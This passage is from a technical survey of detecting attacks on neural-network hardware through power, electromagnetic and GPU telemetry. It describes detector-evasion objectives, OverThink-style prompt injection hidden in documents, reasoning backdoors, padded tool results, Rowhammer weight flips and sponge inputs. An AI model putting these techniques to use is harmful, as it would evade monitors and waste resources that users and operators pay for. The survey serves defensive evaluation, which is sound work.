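EMShepherd records the chip's radio emissions through a probe placed close to it. It needs only this recording and the predicted class, with no software on the device and no access to the input image or the model's weights. Ding and colleagues tested it on a board with a Xilinx neural network accelerator running LeNet-5, a small network that sorted greyscale images of clothing into ten classes.

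The detector cuts each recording into segments that roughly correspond to layers or parts of layers. It converts each segment into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and keeps 15 narrow bands around the accelerator's operating frequency of 150 MHz. For each segment, a separate neural network predicts from the spectrogram alone what kind of clothing the picture shows. For most segments, these predictions were right 23 to 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

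The guesses don't have to be very accurate, because the detector uses the pattern of scores across all segments. It joins the scores into one list and gives them to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each clothing class has its own autoencoder, which the team trained only on ordinary pictures. The detector picks the autoencoder for the class that the classifier has predicted and computes

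loss = reconstruction error + λ × (departure of the compressed scores from a bell curve)

where λ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. If an attack has turned a sandal into "trousers", the segment scores will not look like those of real trousers. The autoencoder reconstructs them badly, the loss passes a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm.

At a false-positive rate of 10%, EMShepherd caught between 67.4% and 100% of PGD attacks, depending on the attacker's target class, and between 65.6% and 100% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. The averages across the ten classes were about 91% and 94%, respectively. PGD attacks were hardest to catch when the target was a T-shirt, a coat or a shirt, which the classifier often confuses. For those three targets, MagNet, an older detector that examines the image itself, caught 82 to 88% of PGD attacks, compared with EMShepherd's 67 to 75%.

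A false-positive rate of 10% is high for continuous use. At that rate, a camera that classified one ordinary picture a second would raise about 8,640 false alarms a day. The detector also took 169 milliseconds to decide after the classifier finished, though Ding and colleagues expect to shorten this by processing the segments in parallel.

### One power recording per input

AdvScan is for device owners who bought the model on their device from a supplier and cannot inspect it. The owner puts a 10-ohm shunt resistor in the device's power supply line and records the voltage across it. By Ohm's law, this voltage is proportional to the current, so the recording shows how the chip's current changes.

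Noise made single recordings of an ordinary picture and an altered one look almost identical. Paul and Zuzak first dealt with this by averaging 150 recordings of each kind, all from pictures that got the same answer. They then compared both averages with a template made by averaging 150 ordinary recordings. This revealed a difference, but the method does not work against an attacker who submits an altered picture only once.

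The actual detector therefore filters each recording instead of averaging many. All the recordings had a peak at 26.25 MHz, which the researchers attribute to the chip's computation, and the filter keeps only frequencies within 10 kHz of it. For each class, the detector uses about 100 filtered recordings of different ordinary inputs. It chooses one at random as the template, so the template in the finished detector is a single recording and not an average. It then calculates how similar each of the others is to the template using the Pearson correlation:

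r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

where a and b are the two recordings and ā and b̄ their means. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. When a new input arrives, the detector correlates its recording with the template for the predicted class.

AdvScan records only the network's last layer. When Paul and Zuzak tried one PGD example on every layer of two networks, the difference was clearest in the last. In the tests, signals from the chip marked when the layer began and ended. The buyer of a sealed model could not add such signals and would have to find the layer by its pattern in a longer recording. Paul and Zuzak suggest a method for this, but any error in lining up the recordings would lower the correlations of harmless inputs too.

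The filter may also remove much of the useful signal. A filter 20 kHz wide takes about 0.05 milliseconds to respond to a change, and a recording of 5,000 samples from the external converter lasts only 0.048 milliseconds. If the recordings behind the main results were this short, filtering would leave something close to one steady oscillation. Pearson correlation is unaffected by the oscillation's strength, so the result would depend mostly on its timing, and it is hard to see how timing reflects which neurons were active.

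The version that runs entirely on the microcontroller would need a different filter from the one in the paper. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal at its true frequency requires more than 52.5 million samples a second, but the chips' own converters take about 5 million, so the signal would appear at a lower frequency.

### Turning a similarity into an alarm

Even two ordinary recordings never match perfectly, so the detector has to decide how far a similarity can stray before it counts as abnormal. AdvScan does this with a one-sample t-test, which normally checks whether the mean of a set of measurements differs from a given value:

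t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

Here x̄ is the mean of n measurements, s is their standard deviation, and μ₀ is the value to compare with the mean. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme. AdvScan raises an alarm when p is below 10⁻⁵.

The result depends heavily on what n stands for. If n is the number of ordinary similarities, 100, and the new similarity replaces μ₀, dividing s by √100 makes the allowed range ten times narrower. The detector would then flag any input more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the ordinary mean. If the similarities follow a bell curve, it would flag about 64% of harmless inputs, which contradicts the tests, where there were no false alarms.

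The test makes more sense if n = 1, for the single new recording, and s comes from the ordinary recordings. The limit is then about 4.7 standard deviations, and roughly one harmless input in 100,000 should exceed it. Paul and Zuzak probably did this, since they describe the single recording at run time as n = 1.

This estimate of one in 100,000 assumes that the similarities follow a bell curve. The researchers checked this for all ten classes of an image dataset and found no significant departure from a bell curve. But each check used only 100 values, which provide very little evidence about events as rare as one in 100,000.

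The test also assumes that the measurements are independent. Paul and Zuzak argue that they are, because each recording comes from a separate run of the model. But all the similarities are measured against one template, so an unusual template will shift them all together. The detector compares the new recording with the same template, so the shift affects both sides of the comparison, which limits the harm. A badly chosen template would mainly make attacks harder to notice.

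Changes over time threaten the assumption more. If the owner makes all the ordinary recordings on one afternoon, they share the same temperature and supply voltage. A recording from a cold morning a month later may differ from all of them even if there was no attack. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that ageing and changing conditions can cause false alarms, and recommend making new reference recordings periodically.

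### AdvScan's results

The tests covered three small models on two microcontrollers with different Arm processors. One model recognised spoken commands, another classified small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and the third read handwritten digits (MNIST). The attacks were FGSM, PGD and three versions of Carlini–Wagner, at various strengths.

| Data | Model | Inputs per microcontroller | Attacks missed on the STM32F303RC | Attacks missed on the STM32L562RE |
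|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three-layer network | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Colour photographs | ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Spoken commands | DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

Across 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. On the microcontroller itself, a decision took about 2.6 milliseconds, compared with just under 1 millisecond for the model alone. A device could hold back each answer until the check was complete, or act at once and risk an alarm coming slightly too late. Sending the recording to a second chip raised the estimated total to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

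The absence of false alarms is hard to interpret because Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of the inputs were harmless. If 10,000 were, seeing no false alarms would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.03%. At 0.03%, a device that checks one input a second would raise about 26 false alarms a day.

### Attackers who know the detector

Ding and colleagues consider it extremely hard to design an adversarial example that also produces the right radio emissions, because the emissions depend on the data in a complicated way. They did not test this. The complexity is weak protection, since an attacker can search by trial and error without understanding the relationship.

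Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knew AdvScan's threshold and could read its p-values. This attacker began with a strong alteration to the input and weakened it step by step until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs for each kind of attack, no attack both fooled the model and escaped detection, because the model was always giving the correct answer again by the time the alarm stopped.

However, this attacker only made the alteration weaker. A more capable one would look for a different alteration of similar strength, and reward the search for fooling the model and for keeping the power close to the template at the same time:

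minimise (failure to get the wrong answer) + λ × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation with the template of the target class and λ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. The attacker could buy the same type of microcontroller and measure r directly. A cheaper approach would be to imitate the last-layer activations of ordinary inputs from the target class, since those are supposed to determine the power. AdvScan's threat model even allows for an attacker who owns the model and can calculate these activations exactly.

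Earlier detectors have done poorly against attackers of this kind. In a 2017 paper that Ding and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr argued in 2022 that detecting such examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, which is still an unsolved problem for most models. Noise in the power readings might slow the attacker's search, but it also limits how strict the detector can be without flagging harmless inputs. Until someone tries the stronger attack, AdvScan's 40 misses measure only how it performs against attackers who ignore the detector or evade it in the simplest way.

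An attacker who finds a working alteration by sending the model many variants may also be detectable from the query log. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for changes between consecutive queries in that log.

### Attacks or unusual inputs

An unaltered picture can also be unusual, for example because of fog, a dirty lens or an object the model has never seen. Neither team tested its detector on pictures like these. Paul and Zuzak drew their reference inputs at random from the model's own training data, which probably varies less than what a camera would record outdoors. They also acknowledge that an alarm does not show whether the cause is an altered input, an altered model or a hardware fault.

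One test of EMShepherd suggests that the detector does not react to every change in a picture. Ding and colleagues retrained the clothing classifier on FGSM examples with their correct labels, so that it learned to classify them correctly. EMShepherd then flagged only 5.1% of the FGSM examples but all of the Carlini–Wagner examples, which still fooled the classifier. AdvScan also stopped raising alarms when alterations became too weak to change the model's answer, although their smaller size could also explain this.

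Both results are consistent with a detector that reacts when the network's internal activity does not match its answer. This mismatch can also occur when the network misclassifies an ordinary input. The original clothing classifier was wrong on about 9% of ordinary pictures. If it mistook a blurred sandal for a sneaker, its emissions might still resemble those of a sandal, and the mismatch could trigger the detector just as an attack would.

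An alarm about a model's ordinary mistake may be as useful to a medical device's owner as one about an attack, but it would mislead someone investigating a break-in. A fair test would include ordinary mistakes, and random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, and report the alarm rate for each separately. If AdvScan's harmless inputs included many ordinary mistakes, its lack of false alarms would suggest that it responds to something more specific than a mismatch, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

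### From microcontrollers to shared GPUs

Microcontrollers are unusually easy to monitor because they handle one input at a time and do little in parallel. A recording made while a microcontroller runs a model's last layer therefore contains little besides one input's data. A GPU in a data centre performs thousands of operations at once, usually for a batch of requests from several customers.

In EMShepherd's tests on a larger network that classified colour photographs, guesses based on emissions from the first four convolutional layers were right 42 to 49% of the time, but guesses from the fifth were right only 27% of the time. Ding and colleagues explain that many of the fifth layer's neurons compute at once, so their emissions blur together. The complete detector still worked on this network, with F1 scores from 0.821 to 0.906 depending on the target class.

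Batching would make the signal even harder to detect. Suppose each request adds its own random variation to the chip's power, and an altered input shifts the power by five standard deviations when it runs alone. In a batch of B requests, the random variation grows by a factor of √B while the shift stays the same size. With 32 requests, the shift is only 5 / √32, or about 0.9, standard deviations of the batch's variation, too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in other customers' requests.

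The usual GPU readings are also far too slow. AdvScan's external converter takes 105 million samples a second, and its recording of the last layer lasts 0.048 milliseconds. Even at 450 NVML readings a second, the highest published rate, more than 40 such recordings would fit between two readings. A probe on the GPU's supply cable is much faster but may still be too slow. EMShepherd's accuracy on its first segment fell from 65% to 32% when the sampling rate dropped from two billion to one billion samples a second, on a chip running at only 150 MHz. Ding and colleagues exclude cloud services, and Paul and Zuzak tested only microcontrollers.

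Large numbers of identical devices would also be a problem, because two chips of the same type differ slightly. Danial and colleagues trained their attack on several devices so that it would work on a new one. AdvScan needs new reference recordings whenever the hardware or the model changes. Paul and Zuzak showed that it works on two types of microcontroller, but they did not show that a template from one chip works on another of the same type. A manufacturer might therefore have to calibrate every camera separately.

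Language models pose a problem that better sensors would not solve. Both EMShepherd and AdvScan compare an input with ordinary inputs that received the same answer, which is practical when the possible answers are ten kinds of clothing. A language model selects each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, and its internal activity depends on all the preceding text. Two requests can produce the same next token for different reasons, so a single template for that token would be little help in identifying which request was an attack.

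## GPU readings as evidence of foreign or altered computation

The readings available from a data-centre GPU are too slow to identify one altered request, but they might still show whether the GPU is running the computation its owner expects. A cryptocurrency miner replaces that computation entirely, skipping a layer removes part of it, and changing the weights keeps every operation but alters the numbers. Attacks that change the GPU's work less require more detailed measurements to detect.

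### What an average hides

NVML reports readings for the GPU as a whole, including power, load, memory errors and traffic on PCIe, the bus between the GPU and the rest of the machine. These readings do not identify the instructions that caused them, and they can miss changes much faster than the sampling rate.

In the attack described in *Bit2Watt*, a tenant makes many GPUs alternate between heavy and light work so quickly that the swings in their power draw disturb the local electricity supply. The tenant is entitled to run every program involved, and the harm comes only from the rhythm of the load. A purpose-built GPU program reached 6,000 swings a second on an RTX 4090. Hiding the rhythm in the training of GPT-2, a small language model, produced slower but larger swings, such as 265 watts at 2,000 a second on an RTX 3090.

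If each reading is an average over T seconds, a smooth swing of f cycles a second keeps only this share of its size:

|sin(πfT)| / (πfT)

At 450 power readings a second, each averaging the power since the last one, the 265-watt swing would appear as only about 19 watts. Averaging over a full second would hide it completely. If the readings are snapshots instead, they would jump between high and low values and still show the size of the swing, but 2,000 cycles a second would look like 200.

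The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the attack from several sets of measurements. It had limited success with the usual cloud and data-centre readings, and the version hidden in training was always harder to detect than the purpose-built program. The classifier did much better with electromagnetic emissions from the power line and the GPU's voltage regulator.

Moving the meter away from the GPU also changes the signal's shape. In a test with six GPUs, the servers' power supplies removed most of the fast component, but the uninterruptible power supply behind them amplified part of the disturbance between 200 and 700 Hz, and the ripple on its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%. A fast meter at the uninterruptible power supply might detect an attack that a rack meter reading once a second would miss, but it could not identify the tenant responsible.

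Averaging matters less for activity that lasts for hours, which is why classifiers for hidden training runs can work with one reading a second.

### Six programs on an L40S

Benda and colleagues claim that NVML readings clearly separate six kinds of activity on L40S GPUs, three normal and three malicious. They recorded each activity for 300 seconds.

| Label | What the program did | Mean power | Reported load | Processor clock |
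|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | 44.6 W | 0% | 0–1,755 MHz |
| Training | Multiplied large matrices without pause | 348.9 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz |
| Inference | Ran a small two-layer network with 40-millisecond pauses | Below 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Ran the training program's multiplication with different scheduling | 87.2 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz |
| Weight theft | Copied 1 GB from the GPU to main memory, repeatedly | 33.6 W | 0% | 210 MHz |
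| Rowhammer | Read constantly from a buffer too large for the cache | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz |

The six activities occupy different areas of Benda and colleagues' graphs, but each area seems to come from a single session. The idle session's 59,660 data points are 20 metrics each read 2,983 times, and successive readings from the same chip are nearly identical. Almost any six sessions would differ in something, such as the room's temperature or the particular card. The researchers report no classifier and no test on recordings left out of the analysis, so the graphs are their only evidence for accurate classification.

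Even within these sessions, distinguishing training from inference depends on averaging the readings. For about its first 30 seconds, the training program ran on a cold chip at nearly the same clock speed as inference, and the readings for the two overlapped.

A more basic problem with the weight-theft recording is that it shows too little PCIe traffic. The program was supposed to copy 1 GB over and over, but the measured rate of 603 kilobytes a second comes to about 0.18 GB over 300 seconds, less than a fifth of one copy. The card's bus is rated at roughly 32 GB a second in each direction, about 50,000 times the measured rate.

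The measured traffic is probably background. The inference program sent slightly more, and the training program received 524 kilobytes a second even though multiplying matrices already on the card needs almost no data from outside. Either NVML did not count the copies or there were hardly any. The other readings favour the second explanation, since a chip at 25 °C with its clock at the minimum looks idle.

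Benda and colleagues call the combination of power below idle and raised PCIe traffic uniquely diagnostic of theft. If the copying hardly ran, the combination is weak evidence of theft. The 11-watt power difference could also come from differences between the cards, since the team used more than one L40S. A copy running at full speed should produce gigabytes of PCIe traffic per second and be much easier to notice than this recording suggests.

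It is also doubtful that the miner was computing. It supposedly ran the same multiplication as the training program, yet it drew a quarter of the power and showed no load. The researchers say this is typical of mining code that evades the load counter. But NVML's load figure counts any running program, so a miner that computes continuously should show a load close to 100%. High clocks and moderate power without load are more typical of a program that has opened the GPU and is waiting.

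The Rowhammer recording is more believable, but a language model that writes text for one user also spends much of its time waiting for memory, because it reads nearly all its weights for each token and does little arithmetic with them. A rule based on this recording could therefore flag ordinary chatbot traffic. The test's inference program, with its tiny network and long pauses, was too unlike a language model to show this problem.

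Benda and colleagues accept that these GPU readings may miss quiet thefts and silent backdoors. They propose stacking a separate security chip on the processor to run additional checks, which they have not yet evaluated.

### Checking each layer against a reference

CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, gives much more detail. It reads the GPU's performance counters, which on a V100 cover 82 kinds of event, including instructions executed and data read from memory. Some counters give a separate value for each of the chip's 80 multiprocessors, the units that execute programs.

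*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses these counters to check that a GPU program behaves as it did in a trusted run. A GPU runs a neural network as a sequence of small programs called kernels, often one for each layer. Comparing the whole sequence with a single reference is unreliable, because a delay in one kernel shifts all the readings after it. ShadowScope therefore divides the recording into segments and checks each one separately.

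The team placed a marker before and after each kernel to identify where it began and ended. The marker is a tiny GPU program that performs atomic compare-and-swap operations, which check and update a shared value in one indivisible step. Ordinary kernels rarely use these operations, so a burst in their count reveals a marker. Markers can also encode the input size so the detector can select the right reference.

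The detector then slides the new segment along the reference to find the best alignment and calculates their correlation. A segment passes if the correlation is above 0.8. The detector raises an alarm only after four failures in a row, so up to three consecutive accidental failures don't trigger one.

In one test, an attacker exploited a memory error to make a network skip a layer, which can reduce its answers to guesses. CifarNet, a small image classifier, normally ran eight kernels. Under attack, the second was missing and the later ones arrived one place early. Almusaddar and colleagues made 100 normal and 100 attack recordings for each of four networks:

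| Network | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | Below 1% |
| SqueezeNet | 100% | Below 1% |
| CifarNet | 92% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 4% |

The averages were 95% and 2%. One false alarm in 50 runs would be too many for a server that runs its model thousands of times a minute, but might be acceptable for an occasional check.

The detector was less accurate on short kernels. When an attack redirected a sorting program to foreign code, the detector caught 87% of cases but also flagged 25% of normal runs. CUPTI took fewer than 20 readings during some of these kernels, too few for a reliable comparison.

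ShadowScope also caught almost every case of memory hammering on an RTX 4060, with an average false-positive rate of 4%. But the normal recordings contained only the monitored program, while the attack recordings also contained a second program that used memory heavily. A detector that flagged any busy second program, even a harmless one, would have scored just as well.

A separate experiment suggests that harmless programs running alongside a model do affect its GPU readings. AlexNet's similarity to its own reference was 0.98 when it ran alone and 0.90 when a simple vector addition ran beside it. Almusaddar and colleagues say this could increase false alarms, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for this case.

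CUPTI also has practical limits. It cannot count certain events together, which limits the combinations a detector can use. It can profile only kernels that share its own context (roughly, the same program's session on the GPU), so one tenant cannot use it to monitor another. Administrators often disable the counters because attackers can use them to spy.

The researchers therefore designed ShadowScope+, which would build the comparison into the chip. The reported overhead, 4.6% on average and 9.2% for CifarNet, comes from a simulation of this design based on a GPU from 2010. It does not measure the overhead of the software version that ran on real GPUs.

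These counters measure how many instructions ran and how much data they moved. Two models of the same shape normally produce the same counts whatever their weights are, so ShadowScope would probably accept a model with a few altered weights. A language model server would also need many references, because batch size and text length change constantly.

### Changed weights and power

Altered weights change which bits switch inside a chip, and therefore its power draw. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used this to check a licensed model whose weights the buyer cannot inspect. It preceded their AdvScan detector and used one of the same microcontrollers. Both measured power with a resistor in the supply line.

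Michscan always gives the model the same test input, so a difference in power should come from the model. While the device is still trustworthy, the owner records one layer's power use 500 times. As in AdvScan, one recording becomes the template, and the correlations of the other 499 with it show how much harmless runs vary. Later, the owner runs the test input five more times and correlates those recordings with the same template.

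The Mann–Whitney U test then compares the two groups by rank, without assuming a bell curve. It sorts all 504 correlations from lowest to highest and calculates

U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁

where n₁ is 5, n₂ is 499, and R₁ is the sum of the five new ranks. If all five new correlations are lower than every old one, R₁ is 15 and U reaches its maximum of 2,495. Chance alone would produce this about four times in a trillion. Michscan raises an alarm when the probability falls below 10⁻⁵.

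Five correlations can reach that threshold without any one being extreme. If harmless recordings are independent, the chance that all five fall in the lowest tenth is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. This makes the test sensitive to small changes in the model, but equally sensitive to the changes in surroundings that can mislead AdvScan. A warm afternoon that pushes one of five recordings made within seconds of each other into the lowest tenth will probably push all five there.

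In 1,600 tests on four small models, Michscan caught every altered model and raised no false alarms. The alterations included retraining a whole model to respond to a hidden trigger, retraining only its last layer on wrong labels, and changing just four weights in that layer. Only 400 of the tests used unaltered models, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

Paul and Zuzak note that cloud customers cannot use Michscan because providers do not give them suitable power measurements. Michscan took 96 million samples a second, far more than NVML can supply. Someone who can read a model's weights can check them more simply by comparing their checksum with a stored one.

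### Flipped bits and error counters

A checksum of the model file does not detect damage that occurs after the weights are loaded into GPU memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of discrete NVIDIA graphics cards. The attack flips a single bit in a weight, the highest bit of its exponent. In the common 16-bit format, setting this bit multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A weight this large can overwhelm the others in its layer and ruin the model's answers.

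Later attacks caused many more bit flips than GPUHammer, which produced about 16 per gigabyte on an RTX A6000. GDDRHammer raised this to 758. *GPUThor* reports 114,488 on the same type of card and 377,552 on an RTX A5000. Its program reads the rows next to its target more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection.

Neither NVML nor CUPTI counts how often a program opens each row of memory, which is what distinguishes hammering from other heavy memory use. Newer memory designs can count row activations, and the *GPUThor* team recommends such counting as a defence. Until GPUs have it, the most direct evidence comes from error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory find and repair faults. On the A6000, one byte of code protects every 16 bytes of data. The result depends on how many of the protected bits flip:

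| Flipped bits | Effect on the data | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|---|
| One | The GPU repairs it | The count of corrected errors rises |
| Two | The GPU detects the fault but cannot repair it, and stops all its programs | A log entry gives the location, and the GPU replaces the memory row at the next reset |
| Three | The GPU can mistake this for a single flip and alter a fourth bit | The GPU reports a corrected error, although the data are wrong |

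A rise in corrected errors is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the repairs worked. *GPUThor* reports that hammering four banks (sections of the memory) with ECC on caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. An attacker who hammers blindly would crash the GPU about once an hour, which would be hard for an administrator to miss. After the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the GPU also flagged itself as defective.

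A more careful attacker can avoid the crashes. The researchers describe a search that increases the hammering gradually and finds the weak bits one at a time, so that two never flip together. The search took about four days on the A6000. Since each flip is a single error, the corrected-error count should rise throughout.

However, this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops. An attacker might fill it before searching, so an administrator should treat a high count that has stopped rising as suspicious.

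Checks must also be frequent. Once the search was complete, the attack gained control of the GPU's memory in less than two minutes, despite ECC. Even after a double flip, GPU programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted data. Reading the error counter with NVIDIA's command-line tool took 178 milliseconds, so a monitor based on it could report the attack but not stop it within those 10 milliseconds.

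A program's run time is a faster clue. A short GPU program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 when the memory corrected an error, because the GPU had to report the new error count to its driver. The researchers used this delay to guide their attack, and a defender could in principle also time a test program. On a busy server, though, many other things could cause a 3-millisecond delay.

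Error counters do not help when ECC is off. The team rented its A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers switch it on. On such a card, a flipped weight could be detected only from the model's answers or by comparing the weights in memory with the originals.

The hammering attack caused no bit flips in tests on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most data-centre GPUs for large models, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The L40S and the RTX 4060 are both from a newer generation than the A6000, and the error counters in Benda and colleagues' recordings stayed at zero even during hammering. Their results and ShadowScope's are therefore about recognising heavy memory traffic, which may not have damaged any data.

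### A trojan in the software that runs the model

An attacker can also alter a model's computation without touching the hardware. The trojan in *(A)iSpy* poses as an add-on that speeds up the runtime, the software that executes the model. From there, the trojan can read and change the numbers that pass between layers.

The per-layer statistics that failed to reveal it follow SAMURAI, an earlier monitoring design. They came from software built into the model, not from GPU counters, so they include activation information that NVML and CUPTI cannot provide.

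The team collected 150 recordings without the trojan and 150 with it, 50 for each of three attacks. One attack reduced the model's overall accuracy, another targeted a particular group of inputs, and the third planted a backdoor. The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits.

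The ROC-AUC was 0.492 and the accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. With so few recordings, the true ROC-AUC could be between about 0.43 and 0.56. There may be a faint signal, but even the top of that range is too low for a useful detector of this kind. When the classifier also had to identify the attack, its accuracy was 49.66%, compared with 50% for always answering "no attack".

The researchers explain that the trojan makes small changes that stay within the normal variation between inputs. The version that damages accuracy identifies the most important weights during training and later alters them in less than a millisecond. The researchers suggest that finer measurements, or patterns over many runs, might still reveal the trojan. Another version changes the model's final scores while the model is in use, which adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds per input. A timing monitor might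 detect that delay, but the detection experiment did not include this version.

A reference recording would help only if someone made it before the attack. Michscan assumes that the model is clean when the owner records the template, but this trojan can act during training, before there is a finished model to record. In the attack on a group of inputs, the trojan changed only the training labels. The finished model had the same 49 operations and file size as a clean one and ran at the same speed, so a template made from it would record the compromised model as normal.

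## Latency, energy and memory under requests built to exhaust them

A resource-exhaustion input makes the model do far more of its normal work, without changing the model or its software. Measurements of time, energy and memory can show that a request used a lot of resources, but it is harder to establish why.

### Why some requests cost more

An ordinary image classifier resizes every picture to the same dimensions and performs the same operations on it, so its latency, energy use and memory use hardly vary. They depend on the content of the input when a system does less computation on easy inputs, or when the amount of output isn't known in advance.

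Some chips take advantage of activation sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros takes more energy on these chips. Early exits also save work by letting a network stop after a few layers if its confidence is already high. An input that keeps confidence low has to go through every layer.

Object detectors propose many candidate boxes and then remove duplicates by comparing boxes in pairs. n boxes can require up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that vary their computation with the input.

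A language model needs another pass through the network for each token it writes. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that energy use and delay grow linearly with output length. Reasoning models also write intermediate text before they answer. Providers often hide this text, so a one-line answer may have taken thousands of tokens.

Each token also takes up memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, called keys and values, to avoid computing them again. This key-value cache needs

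2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token. With 36 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, that is about 147 kilobytes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.5 GB of GPU memory.

### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs designed to maximise a network's energy use and delay without being longer than ordinary inputs. On an English–German translator, an ordinary input took 0.056 seconds and 6.4 joules on a GPU. A sponge example took 2.4 seconds and 260 joules, more than 40 times as much of each.

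Dividing energy by time gives an average power of about 113 watts for the ordinary input and 108 watts for the sponge, so a power reading alone would not have revealed the attack. The sponge request used more energy in total because it ran for much longer, which makes the attack visible in energy per request.

Part of the extra work comes from the way these systems split text into tokens. In the team's example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but a single typo raises this to seven. Sponge examples also make translation models produce longer outputs. Random characters can increase energy use for the same reasons. On one language-understanding task, they used 13.5 times as much energy as natural text, while sponge examples used 26.6 times as much. Someone who pastes in a list of part numbers might therefore look like an attacker.

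The team also tested Microsoft's Azure translator, where a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase may be overstated. The 1-millisecond baseline is much shorter than the 56 milliseconds the team's own translator needed, and the researchers suspected that Azure was storing earlier answers. If the baseline included stored answers, it would understate the time a translation normally takes.

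Image classifiers were much less vulnerable. On a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros, sponge images took only 1 to 3% more energy to process than natural ones. The difference was too small to measure reliably on GPUs. Even cancelling the chip's savings completely would add only about 15% for ResNet-18, because the chip already used 87% as much energy on natural images as one without these savings.

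*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training. A poisoned model uses more energy on every input, and the attack can cancel almost all the energy savings from a hardware accelerator. Comparing requests with one another would not reveal the poisoning, because all of them would use extra energy. The owner would need a measurement from a clean model. Work on sponge inputs has also continued, and *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) presents some for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses.

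### Reasoning models and agents

An attacker can make a reasoning model use much more computation without sending it any requests. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides an unrelated, time-consuming problem in a web page or document. When an innocent user asks about that document, the model works on the hidden problem before answering. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on one set of questions and by up to 17 times for coding agents. In a test on OpenAI's o1, they rose by 14.6 times while every answer remained correct, so users had little reason to complain.

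Other attacks make the output longer. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports responses up to 31.5 times their normal length. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a backdoor in the model that keeps it reasoning when an attacker activates it.

Agents that use outside tools have a further weakness, because many resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process a total of

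N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning padded results that seem to call for another step.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of sessions of this kind at providers' list prices. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless session. The gap would be smaller for an agent that normally works for hours, because its harmless sessions would cost more.

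### When one request delays another

A long answer does not necessarily slow down other users. Modern servers use continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) filled 50 to 75% of a server's traffic with requests designed to produce endless output. Other users waited at most 5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens took about 7% longer.

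The delays become serious when the key-value cache is full. The server may then pause a running request to free its memory (preemption), and must later restore or recompute the results it removed. New requests also have to wait. If the server processes requests strictly in order of arrival, one large request at the front of the queue can hold up small ones that would have fitted.

Wang and colleagues compared three earlier attacks with their own, which is designed to fill the cache. The table gives the average time, in seconds, that other users of a server with default settings waited for the first token.

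| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Cache-filling attack, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |

The researchers' own results only partly support their claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack delayed other users of the DeepSeek model more than the plain-text version of the new attack did. Engorgio had no effect on the wait and was the only attack that never caused a preemption. This suggests that long outputs harm other users mainly when those outputs fill the memory.

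Miao and colleagues ran their attack against a language model service on an NVIDIA A800 GPU. The attack slowed the service's responses, and in the worst cases it exhausted the GPU and the service failed completely.

### Finding the request responsible

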